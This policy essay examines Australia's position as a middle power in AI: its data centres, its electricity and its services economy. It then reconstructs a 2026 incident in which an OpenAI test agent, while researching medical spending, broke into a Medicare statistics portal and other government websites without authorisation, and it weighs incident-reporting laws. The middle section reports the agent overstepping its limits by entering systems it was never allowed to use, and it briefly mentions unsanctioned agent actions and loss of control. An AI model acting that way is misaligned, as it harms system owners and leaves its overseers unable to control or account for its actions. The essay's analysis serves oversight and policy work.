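# Australia and AI safety: what a middle power without a frontier lab can do

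## What does it mean to be a middle power in AI?

A middle power in artificial intelligence (AI) is a country or bloc of countries that has no company training the most capable AI models but has some influence over how people use and regulate them. Australia is one. It depends on the United States for those models, and *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026) notes that most of the investment in Australian data centres comes from hyperscalers, the giant American cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google. The Australian government can pass laws, buy services and bargain, but companies in the United States decide what the models can do. How much a government in that position can do about the dangers of AI depends on how the technology works and who can afford to make it.

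### How developers make and run a model

A general-purpose AI model can handle many kinds of task, from translation to computer programming, and it learns them from data instead of following rules written by hand. Developers feed an enormous quantity of text, images and other data to a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. These strengths are called the model's weights, and the long computation that sets them is called training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the raw model, for instance by rewarding the answers people prefer. Much of the work of making it refuse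 dangerous requests happens at this stage.

Running a trained model is called inference. A physical machine somewhere has to work out the reply to every question a user sends. Compute means the chips and data centres that both training and inference need. Newer "reasoning" systems work through intermediate steps before they answer, so each use takes more compute. A country that never trains a model may therefore still need a great deal of hardware, whether its own or someone else's.

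Some developers keep a model's weights private and serve the model over the internet. Others publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run these open-weight models, and their developers cannot recall them. An agent is a model that is given tools, such as a web browser, and carries out long tasks with little supervision.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers.

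### Why two countries lead

By a count that Merchant cites, the United States and China together released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, and the rest of the world released 13. The two countries also host about 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity. Merchant places every model at the true frontier in the United States, with Chinese developers some months behind. More recently, Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* attributes nearly all the estimated training compute in one large database of models to the same two countries, in a chart that runs to August 2026. The database covers only a selection of models.

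Frontier development needs compute, talent and capital together in one place. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Merchant cites a far larger estimate, around US$500 billion, for frontier development as a national effort, since a country that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep spending after its first model. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (July 2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that the gap widens by the month because the leaders' models help engineers build more capable ones, their revenue buys more chips, and their users supply more data.

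*Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that a group of "AI bridge powers", largely the same countries as the middle powers, could pool European and other compute and probably produce frontier models within a few years. It concedes that keeping up afterwards would take considerably more investment. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure may overstate the available talent, since it would include an Australian who moved to San Francisco and has no plans to return. In January 2025, Leicht advised middle powers to stay out of a race they could not win, but in a later interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, recommended that they band together and build. Both proposals rely on coalitions, so neither contradicts Merchant's view that a single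 country of Australia's size has no credible path to a frontier model.

### Who counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Some define it by military and material strength, others by regional influence, conduct in international bodies, or how a state describes itself. Writers on AI governance have narrowed the term in two ways.

One definition of a middle power is based on wealth. Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* applies the term to the "most advanced economies that are not the US or China". A footnote in Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* offers the G20 minus those two countries as a rough proxy, with Britain first among the rest. By this definition, middle powers have a lot to lose and something to bargain with.

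Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) proposed the other definition in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They objected that a test of economic advancement leaves out countries whose rules matter for other reasons. Kenya and Nigeria, for example, are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample. They therefore count any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional weight or rule-making lets it influence how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. Without a frontier developer, such a jurisdiction cannot regulate the creation of a model.

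Australia is a middle power under either definition, but the choice affects which questions follow. A definition based on wealth leads to concern about falling behind, while one based on position leads to concern about what the law can reach. Position is the better guide for safety policy because Australian and Kenyan regulators, despite their countries' different economies, both have to govern models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax.

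### The line at 10^26 operations

Schwab and colleagues count a jurisdiction as a middle power if no developer headquartered there had trained a model with 10^26 or more operations by 30 July 2026, according to published third-party estimates. They took the threshold from California's Senate Bill 53, a September 2025 law that defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model on which others can build) trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, while ten thousand such chips would need about four months.

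France and Canada are the borderline cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but the estimated compute for those models is below the threshold. *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list that the research group Epoch AI compiled in 2025, puts Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold.

That figure is partly inferred from test scores, since developers often do not publish how much compute they used. When Epoch AI checked its score-based method against models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a range of up to five. A fivefold error would put Mistral Large 2 just over the threshold. Estimates for American models are also uncertain. Epoch AI listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but thought anything from half to twice the threshold likely. The highest estimate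 on the list for a Chinese model was 3.6 × 10^25. On those figures, the threshold test alone would have made China a middle power in mid-2025, a conclusion no one in the debate draws.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" starting at 10^25 rather than 10^26, so Mistral Large 2 is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. A more serious problem is that training compute has become a poorer guide to ability. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains come increasingly from refinement after the main training stage and from extra compute during use, which is not counted in the training total. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, drops fixed thresholds and defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with a boundary that moves as the technology does. This definition describes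 frontier AI more accurately, but it gives lawyers no fixed number to check.

The crude number is accurate enough for sorting countries. Australia is not a borderline case, and better estimates would probably not change how France or Canada is classified, since Merchant judges that Mistral and Cohere are both slipping further behind the frontier and turning towards services for businesses.

### What can go wrong

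Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. A country that imports its models has to add the risk of losing them. The main dangers are these:

- Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software.
- A model might help a novice develop a biological weapon, a possibility that several developers could not exclude in 2025 and met with additional safeguards.
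- An AI system might come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way back, which Bengio and colleagues judged to be beyond the systems of 2025, although the relevant abilities were improving.
- Agents can cause accidents by doing things nobody authorised, as when Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems and people across ten test runs, in an account published in mid-2026.
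- Cheaper AI-made goods and services from abroad can undercut local firms and jobs, Leicht argues, while the tax revenue from AI swells somewhere else.
- A developer or its government can withdraw a model, as Washington showed in June 2026 with a directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The evidence for these risks is uneven. The World Internet Conference's contributors found that criminal misuse and damage to critical systems have already caused considerable harm, but the conditions that could trigger a catastrophic loss of control remain poorly understood. Economic shock and loss of access are different because even a perfectly safe model would not prevent them. Leicht suggests that the better AI goes for the countries that make it, the more it may disrupt those that do not.

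Precautions against one danger can create another. In 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model from general release and gave it first to the US government and a small number of mostly American firms, so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers had equally strong tools. The restriction was sensible, but Australian organisations were not in that first group and had to wait for the best available means of defence.

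### Where a country without a developer can step in

A middle power without a frontier lab can try to influence what data developers use to build their models, what tests they run before release and what safeguards they add. It can use purchasing rules, conditions on construction and agreements about access to set the terms on which models, and the data centres that run them, enter the country. It can also limit the damage from a failure, for instance by strengthening critical infrastructure or preparing institutions to respond. Bengio and colleagues treat this third approach, resilience, as a necessary layer because the other safeguards will sometimes fail.

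A middle power has the least control over how models are built. It has no developer at home to inspect, and a foreign company can decide that a small market is not worth the trouble of complying with its rules. The mandatory Australian Standards for AI, which the government announced in July 2026 but has not yet put into law, face this problem. A middle power has more control over how AI enters the country, because it controls its own land and purchasing, though the companies it deals with can still refuse its terms. Preparing for damage at home needs the least cooperation from abroad, but it does not make the damage less likely to start.

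Leicht argues roughly that a middle power should leave model-building to others and concentrate on what happens within its borders. On this view, Washington will not let foreign rules bind American developers, and the practical work lies in governing how people deploy models. Leicht may well be right about where the leverage is, but that does not mean rules on deployment can replace rules on development. Schwab and colleagues hold that duties at one stage cannot straightforwardly substitute for duties at the other.

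They give the example of image models that can produce sexual images of children. Training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can do this. If a country only makes it a crime to create or possess such images, police can prosecute the offenders they catch, but by then the images exist, and the model can still make more for users in any country. Suppose instead that the only duty falls on the developer, who must keep such material out of the training data and block requests for it. Someone can still download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it at home, where the developer can't see how it is used or withdraw it. Stopping that person takes criminal law and police. Once an image is circulating, the child in it needs a third group of people to find it and take it down.

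## What do Australia's compute, energy and services expose it to?

Australia has a mid-sized, fast-growing data centre industry that runs on American chips. Its coal-fired power plants are closing, and about four in five of its workers provide services. These facts determine which AI dangers matter most to Australia and what the government can bargain with.

### Data centres and who controls them

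The industry measures data centres by how much electricity their computing equipment can draw. Australia had 1.4 gigawatts (GW) in operation at the end of 2025, according to the market-research firm DC Byte. One gigawatt would supply almost a million homes. The United States Studies Centre's *Powering the cloud* gives the same figure for Australia and 53.7 GW for the United States, which has 38 times the capacity and about twelve times the population. These totals include computing other than AI, such as storing email and processing payrolls. AI accounts for an estimated 54 per cent of world demand for data centre capacity, though the share in Australia may well differ.

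Estimates of Australia's future data centre capacity vary widely. DC Byte's *Australian Data Centre Forecast Report* predicts 3.2 GW in operation by 2030. In *Built to scale* (June 2026), the law firm Allens counted about 14.8 GW of planned and existing assets. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the country's main power systems, reported in *Forecasting growing data centre demand* (August 2026) that it knows of 225 projects totalling 67 GW. This is close to the combined capacity of all generators now on the eastern grid.

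Most of the 67 GW will never be built. Several developers may apply for power to serve the same customer, and some apply before they have land or finance. Oxford Economics' *Estimating Data Centre ‘Phantom Demand’* (2025) estimated that six in every seven megawatts of connection requests were phantom demand of this kind. Developers cancelled 36 per cent of the projects in AEMO's 2025 forecast within about a year.

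A data centre's owner does not necessarily control what runs in it. AirTrunk is the largest owner in Australia, according to Bird & Bird's *Data centres Australia*. Another large owner, NEXTDC, is Australian, though Allens advised a Canadian pension fund on investing A$1.7 billion in it. The hyperscalers also build their own data centres. Whoever owns the building, the chips are American designs, and American companies run most of the cloud layer, the software that rents out the machines and controls who can use them.

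Merchant gives the example of NEXTDC's A$7 billion partnership with OpenAI, in which the Australian company supplies the building but OpenAI's models reach customers through Microsoft's cloud. If Microsoft or OpenAI turned the service off, NEXTDC could not restore it. A few Australian companies, such as AUCloud and Vault Cloud, run their own cloud layer, but they are tiny compared with the hyperscalers, they also need imported chips, and none of them hosts a frontier model.

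Public research computing is separate and much smaller, and is mostly at two national centres, the National Computational Infrastructure in Canberra and Pawsey in Perth. A university team that wants to test a large open-weight model competes for time on these machines with other scientists, such as climate modellers and astronomers.

### What the investment figures measure

By Merchant's count, American hyperscalers have disclosed investments of about US$36.2 billion in India, US$18.1 billion in Japan and US$16.5 billion in Australia. On these totals, Australia is a significant host, but an American company could manage without it. Per person, the investment is roughly US$590 in Australia, US$150 in Japan and US$25 in India. The totals are the better guide to Australia's bargaining power, while the per-person figures better show how far American cloud companies have already moved into a fairly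 small economy.

Both totals count commitments, not compute. These commitments are often spread over several years, and companies can delay or drop them. The totals also leave out companies such as AirTrunk and NEXTDC, and they don't show how many AI chips will arrive or whether Australians will get priority access to them.

Australia ranks third of three by one count, but other measures support calling it a world leader. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 cited announcements from 2023 to 2025 that could total more than A$100 billion, according to Bird & Bird. Allens cites a ranking that made Australia the world's second-largest destination for data centre investment in 2024, with US$6.7 billion.

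Private capital expenditure rose 12.2 per cent in the September quarter of 2026, the largest rise since the mining boom in 2011. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) attributed the rapid growth to server racks and processing equipment (*Data centre investment continues to drive new capital expenditure*, 2026). The economy grew only 0.3 per cent in that quarter, and imports offset part of the contribution from data centres (*Australian economy grew 0.3% in the September quarter*, 2026).

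Most of the cost of a data centre is chips and servers, which come from abroad. CommBank's *Australia’s data centre boom* (2026) estimates that the building boom will add only about 0.2 percentage points to economic growth in each of 2026 and 2027. Data centres also employ few people once they open. ABS's *Spotlight* (2026), an article on how data centres appear in the national accounts, expects wider productivity gains to depend on whether other industries use cloud computing and AI. Australia therefore stands to gain most from using AI, which also makes it dependent on the suppliers.

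### Electricity and water

Data centres on the eastern grid, which serves every state except Western Australia, used about 5 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in the year to June 2026, around 3 per cent of the grid's consumption. AEMO expects them to use about 15 TWh, or 7.8 per cent, by 2029–30, and about 34 TWh, or 13 per cent, by 2035–36. Ordinary businesses and heavy industry would each still use more than data centres.

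AEMO expects mature data centres to use about half the power their connections allow. On that assumption, the forecast of 34 TWh a year implies roughly 8 GW of connections, including those of existing centres, so it already leaves out most of the 67 GW of proposals.

The forecast could still be badly wrong. Oxford Economics' *Data Centres Energy Demand Outlook in Australia* (2026), which presents modelling done with AEMO, gives a range of 15 TWh to more than 52 TWh for 2035–36. The central estimate for that year rose by 47 per cent between the 2025 and 2026 editions. Even the lowest figure is about three times present use, so planners can be confident that demand will grow but much less confident about how many power lines to build.

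The national percentage also doesn't show that the load is concentrated in two states. New South Wales has 66 per cent of data centre demand on the eastern grid and Victoria has 30 per cent. Oxford Economics expects data centres to use 19 per cent of grid electricity in those two states by 2035–36.

New South Wales and Victoria are closing old coal plants, and households are switching from gas to electricity for heating. In August, AEMO's *2026 Electricity Statement of Opportunities* (2026) compared expected shortfalls with the official reliability standard, which allows 0.002 per cent of demand to go unmet in a year. If only well-advanced power projects go ahead, both states would breach the standard from 2030–31. If government-backed projects and new transmission lines also arrive on time, they should stay within it until 2033–34. Data centres are only one cause of the expected shortfalls,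 but governments can attach conditions to a new data centre more easily than to large numbers of household heat pumps.

Australia has plenty of renewable energy, which supplied 42.1 per cent of the eastern grid's electricity in the June quarter of 2026 (Melbourne Energy Institute, *QED Q2 2026 MEI Briefing*, 2026). But solar power alone suits data centres poorly, because they draw nearly the same power at midnight as at noon, while solar output stops at night and falls in winter, when electric heating raises demand. A data centre running on solar therefore also needs batteries, wind farms, transmission lines and some gas, and AEMO warns that many proposed wind farms face obstacles to finance and approval. Bird & Bird report that AirTrunk could get a guarantee of only 75 per cent of the power it needed for one large Sydney site.

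Water is the other physical limit. In his July speech *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called Australia the sunniest continent but also the driest. He said the planned Australian Standards for AI would make data centres keep their water use down and pay for any extra water infrastructure. Saving water can conflict with the energy goal, because evaporative cooling saves electricity but consumes water, and systems that recirculate their water often need more power.

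### Are land and sunshine scarce?

Albanese argued in the same speech that Australia has "the advantage of geography", because AI needs land and energy and a country with both can set the terms. This is true only if companies cannot easily find land and energy elsewhere. Under Merchant's stricter test, an asset gives a country leverage if the AI supply chain cannot function without it, engineers cannot design around it, and few other countries can supply it. Land and power easily meet the first two conditions, but the third is harder to meet.

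Australian customers have so far attracted data centre developers, and sunshine has mattered little. Developers have built in Sydney and Melbourne, close to their customers, while Queensland, which is very sunny, has about 1 per cent of data centre demand on the eastern grid. Oxford Economics estimates that only 5 to 10 per cent of Australia's present capacity might serve users overseas. That estimate is rough, because it comes from comparing the region's data centre capacity with the size of its economies and not from traffic records, but it is consistent with where developers have built.

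South-East Asia is a strong competitor for inference. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand all host substantial data centres and are nearer to most of the region's users. Merchant accepts that Australia offers nothing scarce as an inference hub and bases the case on training, which can happen far from any customer and needs a lot of power in one place.

The Gulf states can offer many of the same advantages for training. They have desert, strong sun, their own gas for power at night, and state investment funds that can pay for construction. Australia's advantage over them is political. It belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, it hosts the joint intelligence base at Pine Gap, and the US government has certified its export controls as comparable to American ones. These ties matter to a company worried about someone stealing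 a half-trained model.

Canada is a stronger competitor because it is also in the Five Eyes and is close to the American companies that would be the tenants. It also has land and large hydroelectric dams, which can generate power at night and during windless winter weeks. Merchant calls Canada the closest comparator and argues that Australia must move first, because whichever country becomes the training hub will keep the business for decades. Merchant may be right, but a country competing for the same tenants is poorly placed to demand strict safety conditions or generous access terms.

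Faster grid connections could give Australia a temporary edge. Merchant reports waits of four to seven years for a grid connection in Virginia, whereas large data centres in Australia aim to switch on about two years after applying, according to AEMO's *Digital demand surge*. That target will be harder to meet as the queue grows. Many countries have land and sunshine, but fairly few trusted allies can provide power quickly for now. Australia has firmer leverage over the smaller set of data centres that handle sensitive Australian work, because that work has to stay in the country.

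### A services economy

In February 2026, Australia had about 14.8 million workers, roughly 79 per cent of them in services, based on the industry totals in Jobs and Skills Australia's *Industry profile* (2026). An older OECD study put services at about 80 per cent of domestic production. Health care and social assistance is the largest employer, with 2.4 million workers. In October, the ABS reported in *Improvements to the measurement of health care and social assistance* (2026) that the industry had also become the largest by value.

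Finance employs only 3.7 per cent of workers, but a failure in payments would stop nearly every other business. Education employs 9 per cent and is also a major export. Foreign students and related travel brought in A$51.5 billion in 2024, about two-fifths of all services exports, while financial services earned A$4.8 billion, according to the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Services trade policy* page. If AI tutors or foreign online degrees drew some of those students away, Australia would lose export income. But many students also come for the visa, the work and life in Australia, which a chatbot can't offer.

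Public administration and safety accounts for another 6.5 per cent of jobs, and the federal government has taken up AI quickly. The journalist Karen Middleton recounts in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (2026) that it first tried to stop public servants from using personal AI accounts for work and found that it could not. By August 2026, the public service had a central AI portal, a service-wide licence for Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a chief AI officer in every department. Merchant notes that GovAI, the platform for government agencies, runs on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Amazon alone will operate the A$2 billion cloud for Top Secret material, which the government expects to open in 2027, and no other platform exists at that classification.

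AI has not yet caused large job losses in Australia. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *AI and employment in Australia* (July 2026) sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work generative AI could automate. Employment in the most exposed fifth grew 5.6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and February 2026, compared with 9.5 per cent in the least exposed fifth. The most exposed fifth includes clerks, accountants, receptionists and programmers. About 56 per cent of its workers are women, and 44 per cent have a degree, compared with 15 per cent in the least exposed fifth.

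Clerical work was already in decline before ChatGPT, so the department built a statistical model to test whether employment in exposed occupations had fallen below its earlier trend. For an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average, the model estimated that employment was about 2 per cent below that trend. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysts used either of two other measures of exposure, or left the pandemic years out of the baseline. Exposure also need not mean fewer jobs, since the number of programmers, an exposed occupation, grew by 25 per cent.

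DEWR sensibly treats the result as a reason to keep watching, but its data stop in February 2026, and a change in how the ABS classifies occupations has delayed the next update until late in the year. AI has improved considerably since then. The quarterly estimates, though noisy, also show a clearer effect in recent quarters than just after ChatGPT's release. A government that waits for a sharp fall in this series will learn of it months late.

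### From profile to policy

Each feature of this profile suggests a different policy, and most also give Australia some way to respond to the risks they create.

| Feature | Risk it raises | Lever it gives | Policy it makes relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres on Australian soil, with American chips and cloud software | A company or Washington restricts the service | Planning approvals, grid connections, government contracts | Agreements on access and continuity |
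| Data centres crowded into two states with tightening power supply | Shortages, higher bills, public hostility to new centres | Power to refuse or delay a connection | Duties to fund new supply and save water |
| Land, sun and a close American alliance | Costly concessions to attract training that goes to Canada anyway | A bargaining chip while power is quick to connect | Hosting deals tied to security and model access |
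| Banks and agencies that rely on a few foreign providers | One failure disrupts many services at once | Bank supervision and government purchasing | Records of who depends on whom, and tested fallbacks |
| Many clerical and professional jobs | A shock to employment that official data pick up late | Tax, training and income support | Faster monitoring and help that is ready in advance |
| No frontier developer and little research compute | Officials have to take companies' word about their models | Intelligence ties and cyber expertise | A small, specialised testing body |

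Banks and agencies that rely on the same AI provider can be disrupted by the same fault. Suppose ten banks each choose one of three AI providers to screen payments for fraud. At least four of them will share a provider. Each bank may have chosen sensibly, since it picked the best product and had no reason to care what its competitors bought. But a single fault could disrupt payments at all four banks at once. No individual bank can see this risk, but a regulator can by asking all ten for a list of their suppliers.

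A federal agency that uses several AI products may still depend on one supplier. Copilot is a Microsoft product and GovAI runs partly on Microsoft's cloud, so one fault at Microsoft could affect both. A useful record of dependence would have to list the model, cloud and data centre behind each service.

The right fallback depends on what goes wrong. If a data centre loses power, a bank can switch to the same model in another location. If an update makes the model miss obvious frauds, the model in the second location will have the same defect, and the bank needs the previous version or a different model. If the US government restricts foreign access, as it did in June 2026, a second American provider may be subject to the same order. The bank would then need an open-weight model on machines it already controls, or staff who still know how to check a payment by hand.

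Regulators can ask banks to name their suppliers and rehearse switching to a backup, and the government can write the same requirements into its own contracts. But a backup costs money, and an open-weight model will usually be weaker than the one it replaces. A backup is probably worth having for fraud checks and welfare payments, while an agency that uses AI to tidy up its meeting notes can wait for the service to come back.

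## What did the Medicare portal incident show?

A backup helps an agency when it loses an AI service it relies on, but does not protect it from AI systems it never chose to use. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on an internal test broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the break-in until September.

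### From June to September

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal agency that compiles health statistics. It then gained access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for figures on Medicare, on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Canberra.

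OpenAI did not notice the episode for 54 days. Its security team found it on 11 August while searching the records of billions of training and evaluation runs. According to *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026), the company then took another 30 days to tell the Australian government.

At 2.42 am on 10 September, Canberra time, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message the following afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a weakness. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. So did the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the response to major cyber incidents, and the Australian AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tests models. Albanese made the incident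 public about two weeks after the email.

OpenAI had better ways to reach the government. Stone notes that a commercial directory lists about 75 OpenAI staff in Australia, and that the company had hired a lobbying firm and was used to arranging announcements with ministers' offices. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before the email arrived, though Marles did not know whether Altman was aware of the breach at the time.

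### What the agent reached

The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in. The government has also found no evidence of access to patient records, and Stone points out that the statistics portal is separate from the systems that hold them.

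These assurances rest partly on OpenAI's own logs. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). Because the agency didn't detect the breach itself, it is poorly placed to check OpenAI's account of what the agents did. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

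In September, Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). On 10 November he described it as minor for personal privacy, but added that a similar incident elsewhere could have more serious consequences. Both judgements are reasonable. The agent did little damage, but the same long delay could just as easily have followed a break-in to a system that pays pensions.

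### What the rapid review found

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review of the incident. Under its *Terms of Reference* of 24 September, the review was to determine whether existing laws and information-sharing arrangements were adequate for an AI-driven cyber incident. PM&C's partners included Services Australia, the Coordinator, the AI Safety Institute and the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, so some agencies were helping to assess their own conduct. The government published the 18 recommendations on 10 November, accepted them all, and released the review itself later.

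PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but called the company's cooperation since then constructive. It also criticised the government. Agencies had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks, but these did not suit an incident in which nobody intended an attack.

The tabled emails show that OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" and Services Australia dealt with it as one. Staff checked that the weakness was real, started to fix it and alerted their own executives. This is a sensible response to a hobbyist's tip-off, but it gives no one a reason to ask why an American company's software had been inside the server, or whether it had been inside others. PM&C found that officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so the government did not consider its wider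 implications early on.

PM&C also concluded that technical agencies, other responding agencies and the Coordinator needed to share information faster. In its email, OpenAI had said that one of its models was responsible. Someone at Services Australia therefore had the most important fact on 11 September, about a week before it reached the Prime Minister's office.

### The 18 recommendations

The first of PM&C's four groups of proposals is about working with AI companies. Recommendation 1 is to exchange more information and staff with frontier developers, including through secondments and work with a taskforce that OpenAI has set up for Australia. Recommendation 2 is to keep encouraging those developers to base research, training and safety work in Australia, which would give the government more leverage. The June case is a reason for some caution about Recommendation 2, since OpenAI already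 had staff and lobbyists in the country and still wrote to a public inbox.

The second group of recommendations covers reporting. Under recommendation 3, the government should consider requiring reports, by set deadlines, of misaligned behaviour (conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions), cyber incidents involving agents, and other AI safety incidents. Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to support timely reporting, including of near misses, for example by protecting people who make reports.

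A third group concerns regulation and penalties. It includes recommendation 8, under which the Attorney-General's Department would consider new criminal offences.

The remaining proposals concern the government's own readiness. PM&C wants agencies to revise their response plans because AI changes the risk of many kinds of emergency, not only cyberattacks. It also advises them to retire old technology, expose fewer systems to the internet and use AI in their own defence. The government had already ordered departments at the end of September to review the security of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

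Much of the wording is weak. A government that accepts a recommendation to "consider" mandatory reporting has only agreed to think about it. Albanese has since gone further and plans legislation in 2027, with a new regulator to enforce it. Rapid notification of incidents is one of six obligations under consideration, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

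### How a reporting duty would work

A reporting duty was already part of the proposed national rules by 18 September, several days before the public heard about the Medicare portal (cmwlsn, 2026, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*). Britain has a similar gap, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

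The hardest part of a reporting rule to write is the definition of what companies must report. If they had to report only incidents that exposed personal information, the June break-in might not have counted. If they had to report all misaligned behaviour, the regulator would receive too many trivial reports, because models often do small unintended things during testing. A workable rule might require a report whenever an agent enters, or tries to enter, a computer system outside the company without the owner's permission. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which borrows from American rules for aviation and nuclear power, recommends that AI companies define in advance which events count as incidents. They would then have less to debate when something happened.

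The deadline matters because companies like to investigate before they report. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, and had since learned that it was better to give notice with partial information. A law could therefore require companies to say within days which system was affected and whether the weakness was still open, and to give a full account later.

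The deadline also needs a starting point. If it runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company could avoid reporting by not reading its logs. The law could instead run the deadline from when the company should have known, but a regulator would find that harder to prove. A separate duty to monitor agents would probably work better.

At least two parties need the report. The owner of the affected system has to fix the vulnerability, and a central body has to find out whether the same thing has happened elsewhere. A single contact point, staffed day and night, could receive every report and pass it on to the owner.

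Near misses are worth reporting. The agent's failed attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did no damage, but the same agent succeeded against another agency soon afterwards. A regulator that saw a run of failed attempts could warn the likely targets. Near misses will be much more common than break-ins, so companies could report them in regular batches instead of urgently.

The last choice is how the government may use a report. Australia's "limited use" rules restrict how cyber agencies can use what an organisation tells them about an attack, so that victims will ask for help early. PM&C suggests similar protection for AI developers. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was the source of this incident and Services Australia was the victim. If a company reported promptly, a sensible compromise would stop regulators from using the report as evidence against it, but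 still let them investigate the underlying conduct. Companies that reported late or left out important facts would lose the protection.

### The June case under such a duty

Suppose a law had required OpenAI to notify a central contact point within 72 hours of discovering an incident. The table counts days from the break-in on 18 June.

| Step | What happened | What the duty would have changed |
|---|---|---|
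| The agent enters the portal | Day 0 | Nothing |
| OpenAI discovers the break-in | Day 54 | Nothing, unless the law also required monitoring |
| OpenAI tells the government | Day 84 | Notice by day 57 |
| Services Australia reads the message | Day 85 | Contact point alerts the agency by day 57 or 58 |
| The Prime Minister's office hears | Day 93 | Possibly the same day as the agency |

The duty would have saved about five of the thirteen weeks. For a month, OpenAI knew about a security hole in a government server and the agency that could fix it did not. Anyone else who found the hole in that time could have used it.

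A reporting deadline would not have shortened the longest part of the delay, which was the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. It also would not have kept the agent out of the portal or changed which files it read. A company that knows it must report incidents might run its tests more carefully, but that effect is indirect and hard to predict.

The last row of the table depends on the government as much as on OpenAI, because a law that binds developers doesn't ensure that agencies inform each other. If the contact point had treated the notice as an ordinary software flaw, as Services Australia did, the Prime Minister's office might still have waited days to hear about it.

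Following up a report also takes staff time. Stone asked officials how much time the investigation had taken and what other work they had put off, and nobody could say. Requiring AI companies to hand over logs as well as a notice would make the follow-up easier. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its email, but Australia should not have to rely on companies to volunteer them.

### OpenAI's response

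On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. Kwon repeated the apology to the inquiry and promised faster notice through the right channels. By then, the company had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving misaligned agents. It was spending more than US$500,000 a day searching its records with AI models running on about 7,000 chips. Kwon also said that the share of OpenAI's compute devoted to alignment, or making models behave as intended, had risen to a "low double-digit percentage".

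Stone gives OpenAI some credit for publishing a framework for reporting misalignment and for pausing some work with its most capable models while it checked its controls. Stone still wants the law to require disclosure, which seems right because OpenAI chose these measures after a public embarrassment and can drop them once attention fades.

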